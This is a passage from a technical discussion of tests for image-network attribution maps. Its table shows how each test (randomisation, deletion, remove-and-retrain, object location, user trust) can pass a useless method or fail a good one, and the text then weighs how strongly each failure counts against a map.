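### How each test can give the wrong verdict

Each of these tests can pass a useless method and fail a good one.

| Test | A useless method that could pass | A good method that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | noise generated from the weights | one that correctly shows a scrambled network still responding to the object |
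| Deletion and insertion | a search for masks that disturb the network | one that marks a single copy of duplicated evidence |
| Remove-and-retrain | a ranking that uses only the data | one that marks the first of two matching thermometers |
| Known location of the object | a program that outlines objects | one that marks only the corner the network uses |
| Users' trust in a flawed network | a warning attached to every prediction | one that marks a real cue too faint for users to notice |

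Some of these cases have already occurred, such as Bordt and colleagues' tangent-space ranking in the remove-and-retrain test and, in the insertion test, the search methods from the section on removal.

The failures also differ in how strongly they count against a map. A map that stays the same after the last layer is randomized cannot explain the choice between two classes. A low deletion score is much weaker evidence, since replacing the deleted pixels with something else may reverse the result. WOMBAT gives certainty, but only about networks that nobody uses. Clark and colleagues' design works with trained networks, though with less certainty about each map. It keeps the picture and the attribution method fixed and changes only what was useful for the network to learn during training. However, someone has to choose the cue and plant it before training.
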